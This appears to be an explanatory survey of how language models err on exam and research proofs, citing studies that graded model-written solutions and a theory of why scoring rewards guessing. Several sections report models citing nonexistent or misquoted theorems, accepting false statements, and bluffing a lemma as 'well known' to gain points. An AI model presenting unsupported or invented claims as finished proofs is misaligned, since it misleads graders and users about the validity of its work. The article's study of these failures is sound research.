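# How language models fail at written reasoning problems: theorems outside the course and arguments that never conclude

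## How models write solutions, and what lecturers saw when they graded them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Given a statement to prove or an exam question to answer, it writes a solution, which a grader reads and scores. Some wrong solutions contain familiar mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip or a forgotten case. Others rely on a theorem that the course does not allow, whose conditions do not hold in the problem, or that does not exist. A solution can also assume the statement it is supposed to prove. Some solutions never reach an answer because the model keeps returning to the same idea until it reaches its length limit. The text around these failures often reads well, so a grader who skims can easily miss them.

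In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, with 154 different questions in all. Lecturers at the institute, who had for the most part written the questions themselves, marked the answers as they would mark a student's. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best, averaging 59.4% of the points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4V with 58.2%. The students averaged 45.3%, and the other five models all scored below that, with averages from 21.5% to 41.1%.

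Dinh and colleagues hid the names of the models, but the lecturers knew they were grading a model because students usually write by hand, and this could have biased the marks. The models had no time limit and could write at length, which raises the chance that something in the answer earns a point. But the students, unlike the models, had studied the course material for the exam. Images also account for part of the spread in scores, because 33 of the questions involve one and four of the seven models could read only text. On the text-only questions in English, four models beat the student average of 56.5%, and GPT-4V scored highest at 70.8%.

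The lecturers also wrote comments, which are more informative than the marks. Sometimes a model rephrased the task, described in general how one might approach such a task, or wrote other text that was related or looked related, without answering the question. Such text can be decently written and still earn no marks. Some models got stuck in what Dinh and colleagues call decoding loops. On questions of the form "true or false, give a reason", models often wrote "true" and then either repeated the statement as its own justification or argued for the opposite. The lecturers had seen their students do the same.

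One of the ten exams, on the theoretical foundations of computer science, consists mostly of proofs. Only GPT-4V and Claude passed it. Even these two often failed at the proof itself, sometimes at the same step where students go wrong.

None of the lecturers' published comments mentions a theorem from outside the lectures. The closest comment is about the human–computer interaction exam, where many of the theoretical questions depended on course-specific context that the models lacked. The set-up explains much of this. The prompt described the model as a university student, with instructions to answer the question, but included no lecture notes or list of permitted results, although one question in the set opens by referring to what "the lecture" had introduced. The model could only infer what the course covered from the wording of the question.

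Golesteanu and Vowinkel (2024) similarly found that ChatGPT could pass a course on the theory of computing. It handled formal definitions and true-or-false questions adequately, but often made nonsensical claims when it had to write a proof.

The main weakness of the Karlsruhe study was that the graders knew a machine had written the answers. Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) avoided this at ETH Zurich in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*. They mixed solutions by two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, with more than a hundred student submissions to each of two take-home algorithms exams. They lightly edited the layout so that it would not reveal the models, and the graders learned of the experiment only afterwards. GPT-4o failed both exams, scoring 46% where 50% was needed and 56% where 60% was needed. The newer o1-preview passed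 both, with 62% and 92%.

The graders' comments are again more informative than the totals. GPT-4o made claims without adequate justification in seven of the eight exercises, and o1-preview did so in three. Graders did not always deduct points for such claims, because the marking scheme did not require it, so a solution with gaps in its argument could still score well in this study. Confident, well-organised arguments that were wrong took the most effort to grade. The graders had to work out a refutation themselves, which took considerably longer than confirming a correct solution.

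Developers have long since replaced every model named so far. Ruhr University Bochum's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026) reports that 49 mathematicians gave 100 problems to current models in June 2026, and that all but two were solved. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The article reports that he released the proof in November 2026 and that the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct a day later.

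The 2024 scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are less so. Understanding where these errors come from requires a rough idea of how a model produces text.

### How a model produces a solution

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first fit these probabilities to a vast body of existing writing, including textbooks and lecture notes. From this the model learns a great deal of mathematics and also how proofs are usually written, such as which phrases introduce a theorem, where "hence" belongs and what the last line looks like. The program has no separate stage for looking up a theorem or testing its conditions, so any such check has to happen through the same token-by-token process, unless someone connects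 the model to an outside tool.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks the next word. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%, odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so they stay at 4 to 1 when T is 1, rise to 16 to 1 when T is 0.5, and fall to 2 to 1 when T is 2. At zero (greedy decoding), the program always picks the most likely word, and some models then tend to repeat themselves. At any higher temperature, the same model can write a sound proof on one run and a flawed one on the next. This affects how to read the Zurich scores, because Ding and colleagues ran each model three times per exercise and submitted the best response.

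Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, called a reasoning trace or, by many authors, a "chain of thought". OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the earliest such models; the seven models in SciEx wrote no separate draft. In the trace, the model can try an approach, run into a contradiction and start over, as a student might on scrap paper. The grader normally sees only the written solution that follows, so a doubt that appears in the trace may be missing from what is graded. A trace can also loop, repeating the same text or idea without progress, and a long enough loop uses up the permitted length before the model begins the written solution.

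Much of the training behind reasoning models uses problems with a short final answer, often a number. The model writes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with the stored one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers like this method because the comparison is easy to run. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses an automatic grader for short answers that mostly has to match formats. For proofs, it bases its main results on grading by human experts and treats its automatic grader as a reasonable proxy. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that reaches the right answer with a theorem that does not apply gets the same reward as one that reaches it by valid steps. Developers can reward whole proofs instead, but they then need a grader that can tell a valid proof from one that only looks valid.

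### What a proof is, and what to ask of a cited theorem

A proof is a chain of statements that ends with the claim. Each statement must be a hypothesis of the problem, an available result, or something that follows logically from these or from earlier statements. An available result is a definition or theorem that the course or the instructions allow the solver to use without proof.

A short example from number theory shows the parts. Euclid's lemma is the statement that if a prime p divides a product ab, then p divides a or p divides b. The proof starts by assuming that p divides ab but not a.

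1. The only positive divisors of p are 1 and p, by the definition of a prime. Since p does not divide a, the numbers a and p have no common divisor greater than 1.
2. Bézout's identity, an available result in most first courses, then supplies whole numbers x and y with ax + py = 1.
3. Multiplying by b gives abx + pby = b.
4. By hypothesis p divides ab, so it divides abx. It plainly divides pby. So it divides their sum, which is b.

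A reader can point to the source of every line. Only Step 2 relies on an outside theorem, and the citation replaces that theorem's entire proof with a few words. This is legitimate, but it can also hide a bad argument. A citation can fail in four ways: the theorem may not exist as quoted, its hypotheses may not hold, the solver may not be allowed to use it here, or its own proof may depend on the claim being proved.

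A solution can cite a real theorem but state it incorrectly. For example, a proof that every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, apart from their order, might state Euclid's lemma as "whenever n divides ab, n divides a or b." The lemma requires n to be prime. Without that condition the statement is false, since 6 divides 4 × 9 = 36 but divides neither 4 nor 9. A theorem that is false as quoted counts as fabricated, just like one that was invented outright, because neither can support a proof. The grading instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs by language models, call for a very poor grade when a solution cites a theorem that does not exist. They treat an "unpopular" theorem the same way if a quick online search does not find it. This rule is sensible for graders with limited time, but it can penalize a correct citation of an obscure theorem.

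A solution that quotes a theorem correctly must still show that its hypotheses hold. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, and a solution that has tried a few values might apply Euclid's lemma, which requires a prime, to it for all n. At n = 40 the value is 1681, or 41 × 41, so the lemma does not apply. This counts as an inapplicable theorem even though the theorem is genuine and properly quoted. It would still count if every value in the problem were prime, so long as the solution had not shown it. Ding and colleagues saw theorems misapplied in the Zurich exams, but they counted them together with algebra slips, missed edge cases and misused terms, so we can't tell from their tally how common this error was.

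Whether the solver may use a theorem depends on the setting as well as the mathematics. If an exam question asks for a proof of Euclid's lemma, students can't just cite the lemma, even though it is true. More often the boundary is less obvious and depends on the course or the exam. The Zurich exams required students to cite a source for any result that the lectures had not covered, which is much more lenient than a ban. An out-of-course theorem is one that is true and applies to the problem, but that the solver may not use without proof. Graders of model-written proofs treat such theorems differently. One grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to write proofs, ranks the validity of the reasoning first and the constraints of the problem second, and mentions forbidden tools only "if stated". *QEDBench* (2026) uses two rubrics, one for the particular course and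 one for expert readers.

The last of the four questions concerns the theorem's own proof. The proof of Euclid's lemma above uses Bézout's identity and never mentions factorisation into primes. A quicker proof is to write a and b as products of primes, note that p must appear in the factorisation of ab, and conclude that it appears in that of a or of b. This is valid for anyone who already knows that factorisations are unique. A student who is trying to prove uniqueness can't use it, because the argument would be circular, with uniqueness depending on the lemma and the lemma depending on uniqueness. The written solution may still look correct, so the grader has to know which proof of the lemma it relies on, and the solution may not include that information.

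A grader can use a textbook or a search engine to check whether a theorem exists as quoted, and can use the problem and the solution to check whether its hypotheses hold. To check whether the argument is circular, the grader has to go back to the theory behind the theorem. Whether the solver may use the theorem depends on the syllabus or the exam instructions, so a grader who is strong in mathematics but has never seen the course can answer the other three questions and still get this one wrong.

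A grader also has to check whether the solution reaches its conclusion. An attempt to prove unique factorisation might show correctly, with properly cited results, that every number above 1 has at least one factorisation into primes, but stop before showing that there is only one. The Karlsruhe answers that described a general approach without carrying it out also failed to reach a conclusion, and that failure did not depend on a faulty theorem. The two senses of "going in circles" differ in this respect, because a circular proof does reach the claim, having assumed it earlier, whereas a model caught in a loop may never finish its proof.

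## Theorems that do not apply or do not exist

A solution can apply a real theorem without showing that its hypotheses hold, overstate a real theorem, or use one that does not exist. A calculus example shows how all three errors can lead to the same false conclusion.

### One false conclusion from three bad citations

For each positive whole number n, let fₙ be the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals n when x lies strictly between 0 and 1/n, and equals 0 elsewhere. Its graph is a rectangle of height n and width 1/n, so its integral (the area under the graph) is 1 for every n. At x = 0.1, the value fₙ(x) is n for n up to 9 and 0 from n = 10 onwards. At every positive x in the interval, fₙ(x) is 0 once n reaches 1/x, and fₙ(0) is always 0. The functions therefore converge to zero at every point, and the integral of the zero function is 0.

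The standard tool for exchanging a limit and an integral is the dominated convergence theorem. It has two hypotheses. The functions must converge at almost every point, and there must be a single function g, with a finite integral, such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and every x. A solution that checks the convergence and forgets about g can write:

1 = lim ∫ fₙ = ∫ lim fₙ = 0

No choice of g would make this argument work. Between 1/(k+1) and 1/k, the largest value any of the functions takes is k, so g must be at least k there. This interval has length 1/(k(k+1)), so it adds at least 1/(k+1) to the integral of g. The whole integral is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

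By contrast, the functions xⁿ on the same interval never exceed 1, so the constant function g = 1 meets the second hypothesis, and their integrals, 1/(n+1), tend to 0 as the theorem implies. A solution that cites the theorem for xⁿ without mentioning g has the same gap as before, but here a grader can fill it in one line. The two citations could be worded identically, so the grader has to try to fill the gap to find out whether it is harmless.

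A solution can reach the same false equation by misquoting the theorem as "if functions converge at every point, their integrals converge to the integral of the limit." A reader with a textbook can reject that statement without looking at fₙ. A solution could also invent a "bounded area theorem" that allows the exchange whenever all the integrals stay below some fixed number. The grader has no correct version of this theorem to compare it with. The integrals of fₙ are all 1, so they meet its condition, but the conclusion is still false.

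### How often solutions skip a hypothesis

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues counted errors of this sort. They collected 200 proof problems, the RFMDataset, from exams, textbooks, competitions and online media. The problems cover nine subjects, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. In geometry, the instructions ruled out coordinates and parametric equations, because models tended to use them to turn the problems into routine algebra.

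Ten reasoning models, all released by mid-2025, made one attempt at each problem. OpenAI's o1 and the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 proved 14% of the statements correctly. The June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 59.5%. The 2026 version of the paper adds the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 56.5%.

A model judge passed or failed each proof and labelled the errors in the ones that failed. The shares below are averages over the original ten models, and they add up to more than 100% because the judge could give one proof several labels.

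| Error type | What it covers | Share of failed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | 54% |
| Logic violation | A single step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% |
| Vague argument | Intuition or "obviously" replaces a justification | 32% |
| Hidden assumption | A theorem or operation appears without its hypotheses | 28% |
| Invalid construction | The proposed object cannot exist or lacks a required property | 8% |
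| Over-generalization | A few cases stand in for all of them | 7% |
| Boundary neglect | The argument ignores endpoints or edge cases | 7% |
| Circular reasoning | The conclusion serves as a premise | 5% |
| Transformation error | The proof addresses a different or weaker statement | 3% |
| Wrong division | The cases overlap or leave something out | 1% |
| Others | Anything else | 13% |

"Hidden assumption" is the closest match to an inapplicable theorem. One of Guo and colleagues' examples is exchanging a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence, which is close to the mistake with fₙ. Uniform convergence is another condition that permits the exchange on a bounded interval, and fₙ fails it too. But the label also covers operations, such as differentiating a function that may have no derivative, so some of the 28% involves no theorem. None of the ten types is specific to misquoted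 or invented theorems, so the judge would have had to put those under another heading, perhaps "logic violation" or "others".

The share of failed proofs with a hidden assumption varied little between models, from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 33% for the January version of DeepSeek-R1, while the share with vague arguments ranged from 5% to 58%. The June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, but 30% of its failed proofs contained a hidden assumption, nearly the same share. Because it failed less often, failed proofs with a hidden assumption made up about 12% of all its proofs, compared with about 28% for DeepSeek-R1.

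The judge, the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the ten models tested, so its marking may have been biased towards Gemini models. It gave itself 59% and its close relative 59.5%, well ahead of the next model at 37%. Guo and colleagues checked its marking by grading 240 of the answers themselves, 60 from each of four models. Their verdicts and the judge's had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5, tried as a second judge, gave similar scores and a similar spread of error types, which makes it less likely that the Gemini models led only because a Gemini model was marking. The correlation measures agreement on whether a proof passes, so it supports the accuracy figures more directly than the shares in the table. The judge also tended to be too strict and sometimes marked a proof as incomplete for using a theorem that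 the problem didn't mention.

Guo and colleagues tried asking models to review their own proofs, reason rigorously and prove any non-trivial theorem they had used. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro improved from 24.5% to 28%, but OpenAI's o4-mini went from 21% to 20.5%, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 37% to 32.5%. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so changes of this size could be partly luck, but they give little reason to think that such an instruction fixes the failures.

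### Hypotheses added and hypotheses ignored

In *QEDBench*, specialists graded university-level proofs by five models from 2025. Two cases from it show more clearly than the percentages above what these errors look like in a serious proof.

One problem was to prove that every cut in a graph is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some of them. A cut is the set of all edges that run between two groups when the vertices are divided in two. A nonempty cut is minimal if it contains no smaller nonempty cut. For example, in the chain a–b–c, separating b from a and c cuts both edges, and each edge on its own is a minimal cut.

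GPT-5 Pro was among the models that proved this only for finite graphs, although the theorem also holds for infinite ones. The expert who graded the proof noted that it assumed the graph was finite and relied on that assumption for the construction to stop. One can find a minimal cut inside the given cut, remove it, observe that the remaining edges still form a cut, and repeat. This process must end if there are finitely many edges, but it may go on forever if there are infinitely many, and the proof then needs another argument to account for every edge.

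*QEDBench* describes this as hallucinating that the graph was finite. That seems a little harsh, since the solution stated its assumption and many textbooks treat graphs as finite unless they specify otherwise. But if the problem covers all graphs, the solution proved a weaker theorem than the one on the exam.

In the other case, the solutions ignored a hypothesis they needed. The problem concerned the plane dual of a graph drawn in the plane without crossings. The dual has a new vertex in each face (each region of the drawing, including the outside) and, for each original edge, a new edge that crosses it. The definition also requires the dual to have as many faces as the original graph has vertices. The expert pointed out that this is possible only if the original graph is connected, meaning that every vertex can be reached from every other along edges. Several solutions never used connectedness.

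If a plane graph is disconnected, its dual can have fewer faces than the original graph has vertices. A single triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 2 faces, so its dual has 2 vertices and 3 edges. Euler's formula for connected plane graphs, vertices − edges + faces = 2, then gives the dual 3 faces, one for each original vertex. Two separate triangles, side by side, have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces (the two insides and the shared outside). Their dual is connected and has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by the same formula it has 5 faces, although the original graph has 6 vertices.

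The expert gave one such solution half marks. Graders can check whether a proof uses every hypothesis the problem supplies. If it doesn't, either the unused hypothesis is unnecessary or the proof is wrong, and in a textbook problem a wrong proof is much more likely.

*QEDBench* also contains a false lemma. A solution needed to bound the number of connected sets of vertices around a vertex v, in a graph where every vertex has d neighbours, and asserted that there are at most d(d − 1)ᴸ⁻¹ of them. The expert commented that the bound is incorrect and is the main step of the proof. Suppose that L is the number of vertices in the set, that d is 3 and that there are no cycles near v. For L = 4 the formula gives 24, but counting by hand gives 28, made up of 24 chains and 4 stars with three arms. The formula resembles a count of paths that start at v and never turn back, which misses sets that branch.

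### Proofs of false statements

Invented results are hard to count because someone has to search for each one and fail to find it. One way around this is to ask for a proof of a false statement. No valid proof exists, so any claimed proof must contain an error, even if the grader can't find it.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, did this with problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite each problem as a plausible but false statement, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined or discarded the results. One problem from the US olympiad is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. They kept 504 statements, 321 from proof problems and the rest from problems with a short final answer.

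Ten models received the statements without any warning that something might be wrong. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of them. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.6% for o4-mini and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst of the ten. Three GPT-5 mini runs classified the responses by majority vote, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

The rates were higher on statements from proof problems, where GPT-5 accepted 38.9%. Petrov and colleagues also report that models accept false statements much more readily when they can't solve the original problem. GPT-5 accepted 47.7% on the problems it failed and 21.5% on those it solved, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no difference, at 43.2% and 42.4%. Another model judged whether the original problems were solved, so some may be misclassified.

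These results show that the models often produced a complete-looking proof where none was possible. But the false step could as easily be a slip in algebra as a made-up theorem or lemma, and Petrov and colleagues did not count these separately. The rates also don't carry over to ordinary questions, because the instruction to prove the statement implied that it was true, as exam questions nearly always do. All ten models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe the newest ones, although anyone can still download and run GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Qwen models.

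*The Ghost in the Theorem*, an instructor's account of a PhD course in machine learning, describes homework in which students checked proofs written by several publicly available models. The instructor left the proofs unedited and asked students to confirm each one or find the exact place where it failed. Some proofs were correct. Others read smoothly until an equation or symbol appeared without explanation, or a crucial step had no justification. The account names no models and gives no error rates, so it is only an illustration, but every grader of such proofs has a similar task.

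### Invented results in research mathematics

The clearest cases of invented theorems come from research-level questions, where a solver can't rely on a textbook. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared online. Before publication, they tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt each, and the models struggled with many of them. They later published comments on what had gone wrong.

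Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted these comments into types of failure. On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts cited nonexistent lemmas and attributed them to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have cited a made-up paper. On a question in representation theory, a model relied on a "standard" existence result that, according to the mathematician who set the question, has never held.

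Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then ran their own small audit. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from 2025, write eight proofs on three of the questions, and all eight proofs were wrong or incomplete. A program extracted 22 citations and matched 16 to papers in an online archive. The other six remained uncertain, and none was a confirmed fabrication. The matches are limited evidence that the citations were sound, because a single shared surname was enough for a match, and the program accepted an entry that gave Ravenel the wrong initials. Even a perfect match would show only that the paper exists, not that it contains the theorem the proof needs.

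A manual check of the eight proofs found at least one unsupported essential claim in each. One question was whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events, and the correct answer is no. One proof started from the claim that the measure assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler, well-understood measure, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question, though the rest of the proof followed correctly from it. The proof gave no reference for the claim, so a citation check would not have caught the error.

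Some unsupported claims came without a phrase like "fundamental result". In another of the eight proofs, the model used a real integral formula but ignored an extra factor in the question, and the theorem behind the formula holds only without that factor. This is the same kind of error as using dominated convergence without g. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool that searched for stock phrases and asked a model to assess each one. It caught an unsupported claim in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model that wrote the proofs had used a real theorem or a familiar manipulation in the wrong setting, without any such phrase. Eight proofs by one weak model can't establish how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that looking up references is not enough to catch them all.

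### The evidence from newer models

The more recent evidence is less precise. *QED* (2026), which is separate from *QEDBench*, describes a system of cooperating models for writing proofs. It reports that without a dedicated citation checker, "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had problems, including made-up theorem statements, web addresses that do not exist, credit to the wrong source, and papers that did not contain the claim. A proof can still rest on a true theorem credited to the wrong author but not on a made-up one, so even an exact percentage covering all these problems would be a poor measure of the proofs' validity.

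Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, provide better evidence, because specialists refereed every solution without knowing which system had written it. From late May to 1 June 2026, they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses on ten new research problems. The harnesses are programs that call publicly available models many times to produce and check a proof. The systems produced 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one that was acceptable with at most minor corrections. These systems are much stronger than any in the RFMDataset.

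Even so, the referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step. Some attributed a key claim to "standard arguments". Others cited papers that do not contain the result, although the harnesses had tried to check the citations. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. This is a failure of attribution and does not affect whether the proof is valid.

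*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) examines 16 solutions from this batch on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, and the paper merges the referees' objections into 24 distinct errors, or just under two per flawed proof. The sample leaves out one system whose proofs contained many errors each, so this average understates the problem for the whole batch.

Neither *QED* nor the second batch gives a rate of fabricated theorems to compare with the 28% for hidden assumptions or the 29% for false statements. Those two figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 models are closer to what people use now, though they are no longer the newest. There is good reason to believe that the problem persists in them, but little basis for estimating how common it is.

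The organisers of First Proof have since changed how they score incorrect proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third batch, released on 14 October 2026, tested five systems on ten further problems. An incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result received zero for correctness. Under this rule, a system that can't prove the hardest step is better off admitting this than citing a theorem that doesn't exist.

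## Why a model asserts a result when it should admit a gap

The third batch of First Proof is unusual because it penalizes a wrong proof. Most tests of language models give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at OpenAI, argues that this way of marking helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a fabricated theorem counts. Half of the argument explains why errors arise in the first stage of training, when developers fit a model to existing text, and the other half explains why they survive the later stages.

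### Why true training text still leads to errors

A model trained only on true statements can still write false ones. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and suppose that all the training text comes from V. In the recognition test, half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are picked at random from E. Any language model can be used to classify the items, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E.

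The model's misclassification rate on this test sets a minimum for how often it writes something wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ (delta) measures poor fit as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the source.

The proof starts by doubling the misclassification rate, which gives the share of wrong texts that pass plus the share of source texts that fail. Each wrong text that passes has a probability above 1/|E| in the model, so the first share is no larger than the model's chance of writing one of them. The second share is within δ of the model's chance of writing a text that fails. A text that fails is either wrong, which counts towards the error rate, or valid. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so at most |V|/|E| altogether. Adding these two limits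 gives the bound.

When the texts are answers to questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. In the paper's main example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the source always gives a date, but the model's training data did not include these birthdays, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as wrong, including the right one. It misclassifies half the test, and δ is 0 because nothing lies above the threshold. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

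A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model puts all its probability on an answer that never appears in the source, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate drops below zero. But the first stage of training should keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would improve the fit to the training text.

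The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the error rate on arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong right after this stage. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

### Why later training does not remove them

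Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong marking never rewards that answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right then averages 0.2 points by guessing, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and abstaining is better.

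Over a whole test, the difference can change which model ranks first. Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first abstains on the remaining 40, it scores 60. If the second guesses and gets 8 of them right, it scores 68 but makes 32 false statements. A ranking by accuracy puts the second model first. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score would be 68 − 96 = −28.

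If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state t in the instructions. They print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula gives 3, as in the example above. Some exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct points for wrong answers, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too.

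The paper also reviews ten widely used tests of language models. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

The argument is weakest where it links tests to real models. The arithmetic shows how a model with the highest possible score would behave, but not how many of the falsehoods in real models come from developers chasing scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about marking and adds that developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a confident answer whether or not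 it is correct.

### Whether such errors are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) conclude in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can produce a model free of hallucination. Their proof borrows Georg Cantor's method for comparing infinite sets. They list all the models of some broad class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to s₀ differs from the one h₀ gives, the answer to s₁ differs from the one h₁ gives, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A slightly more elaborate definition makes every model wrong infinitely often.

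Kalai and colleagues reply that a system without hallucinations is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Xu and colleagues count every output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Their theorem therefore shows that no model can answer everything, but it leaves open whether a model can avoid asserting things it can't support, which is what matters for written proofs. A solution that points out its missing step is incomplete, but filling the gap with an invented lemma makes it wrong and may mislead the reader.

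A model with a search engine can look up some of what it is missing, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucinations. But when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess over admitting the gap.

### From birthdays to proofs

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other things it has learned. The same is true of some parts of a proof, such as the exact hypotheses of an obscure lemma or the paper it comes from, which may appear only once or twice in the training text. But a solver can test most steps of a proof. The misquoted version of Euclid's lemma fails for 6, 4 and 9, because 6 divides 4 × 9 but divides neither 4 nor 9. A model could try such numbers in its reasoning trace before relying on the lemma.

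Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this second sort to a poor model rather than a missing fact. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets such counts right. Similarly, a model that tests its lemmas should assert fewer false ones. So the estimate based on facts that appear only once applies at best to obscure citations, not to proofs as a whole.

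The general bound also rules nothing out for an exam that mixes proofs with true-or-false questions. The fraction |V|/|E| divides the largest number of valid answers for any question by the smallest number of wrong ones. There are a vast number of ways to write the same valid proof, but a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the fraction is enormous. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions, but a typical university exam mixes formats.

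The theory mostly doesn't cover the use of theorems from outside the course. The paper acknowledges that its definition of an error excludes mistakes that depend on context missing from the prompt. If the prompt doesn't list the permitted results, using a true theorem from a later course is not an error under this definition, though a lecturer may still reject it.

Partial credit rewards an honest fragment, but a model still has a reason to bluff unless the grader also deducts points for the bluff. Suppose a model correctly solves the first part of a 10-point question, worth 4 points, but can't prove a lemma worth the other 6. If it admits the gap, it earns 4. If it calls the lemma "well known", it earns 10 when the grader accepts this and still earns 4 when the grader doesn't. With a 20% chance of acceptance, the bluff averages 5.2 points. The grader would have to deduct more than 1.5 points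 for each unsupported claim it rejects to make admitting the gap score higher on average. The Zurich graders often deducted nothing, and a model judge that gives generous credit for fragments would have a similar effect.

The proofs of false statements that Petrov and colleagues collected only partly fit this account. GPT-5 was more likely to produce one when it couldn't solve the original problem, as expected if models bluff when they are stuck, but GPT-OSS-120B showed no such pattern.

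### Fabricated checks in logic puzzles

Testing whether difficulty leads to fabrication requires problems whose difficulty can be measured and whose answers a program can check. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates such problems from logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", whose variables can be true or false. In the simplest of the five kinds of puzzle, the model only has to decide whether any values make every clause true. In the second it must find such values, and in the third it must find values that make as many clauses true as possible. The last two kinds start from clauses that can't all be true together. In one, the model must find a minimal set of clauses to remove so that the rest can all be true, and in the other it must find a minimal set of clauses that conflict.

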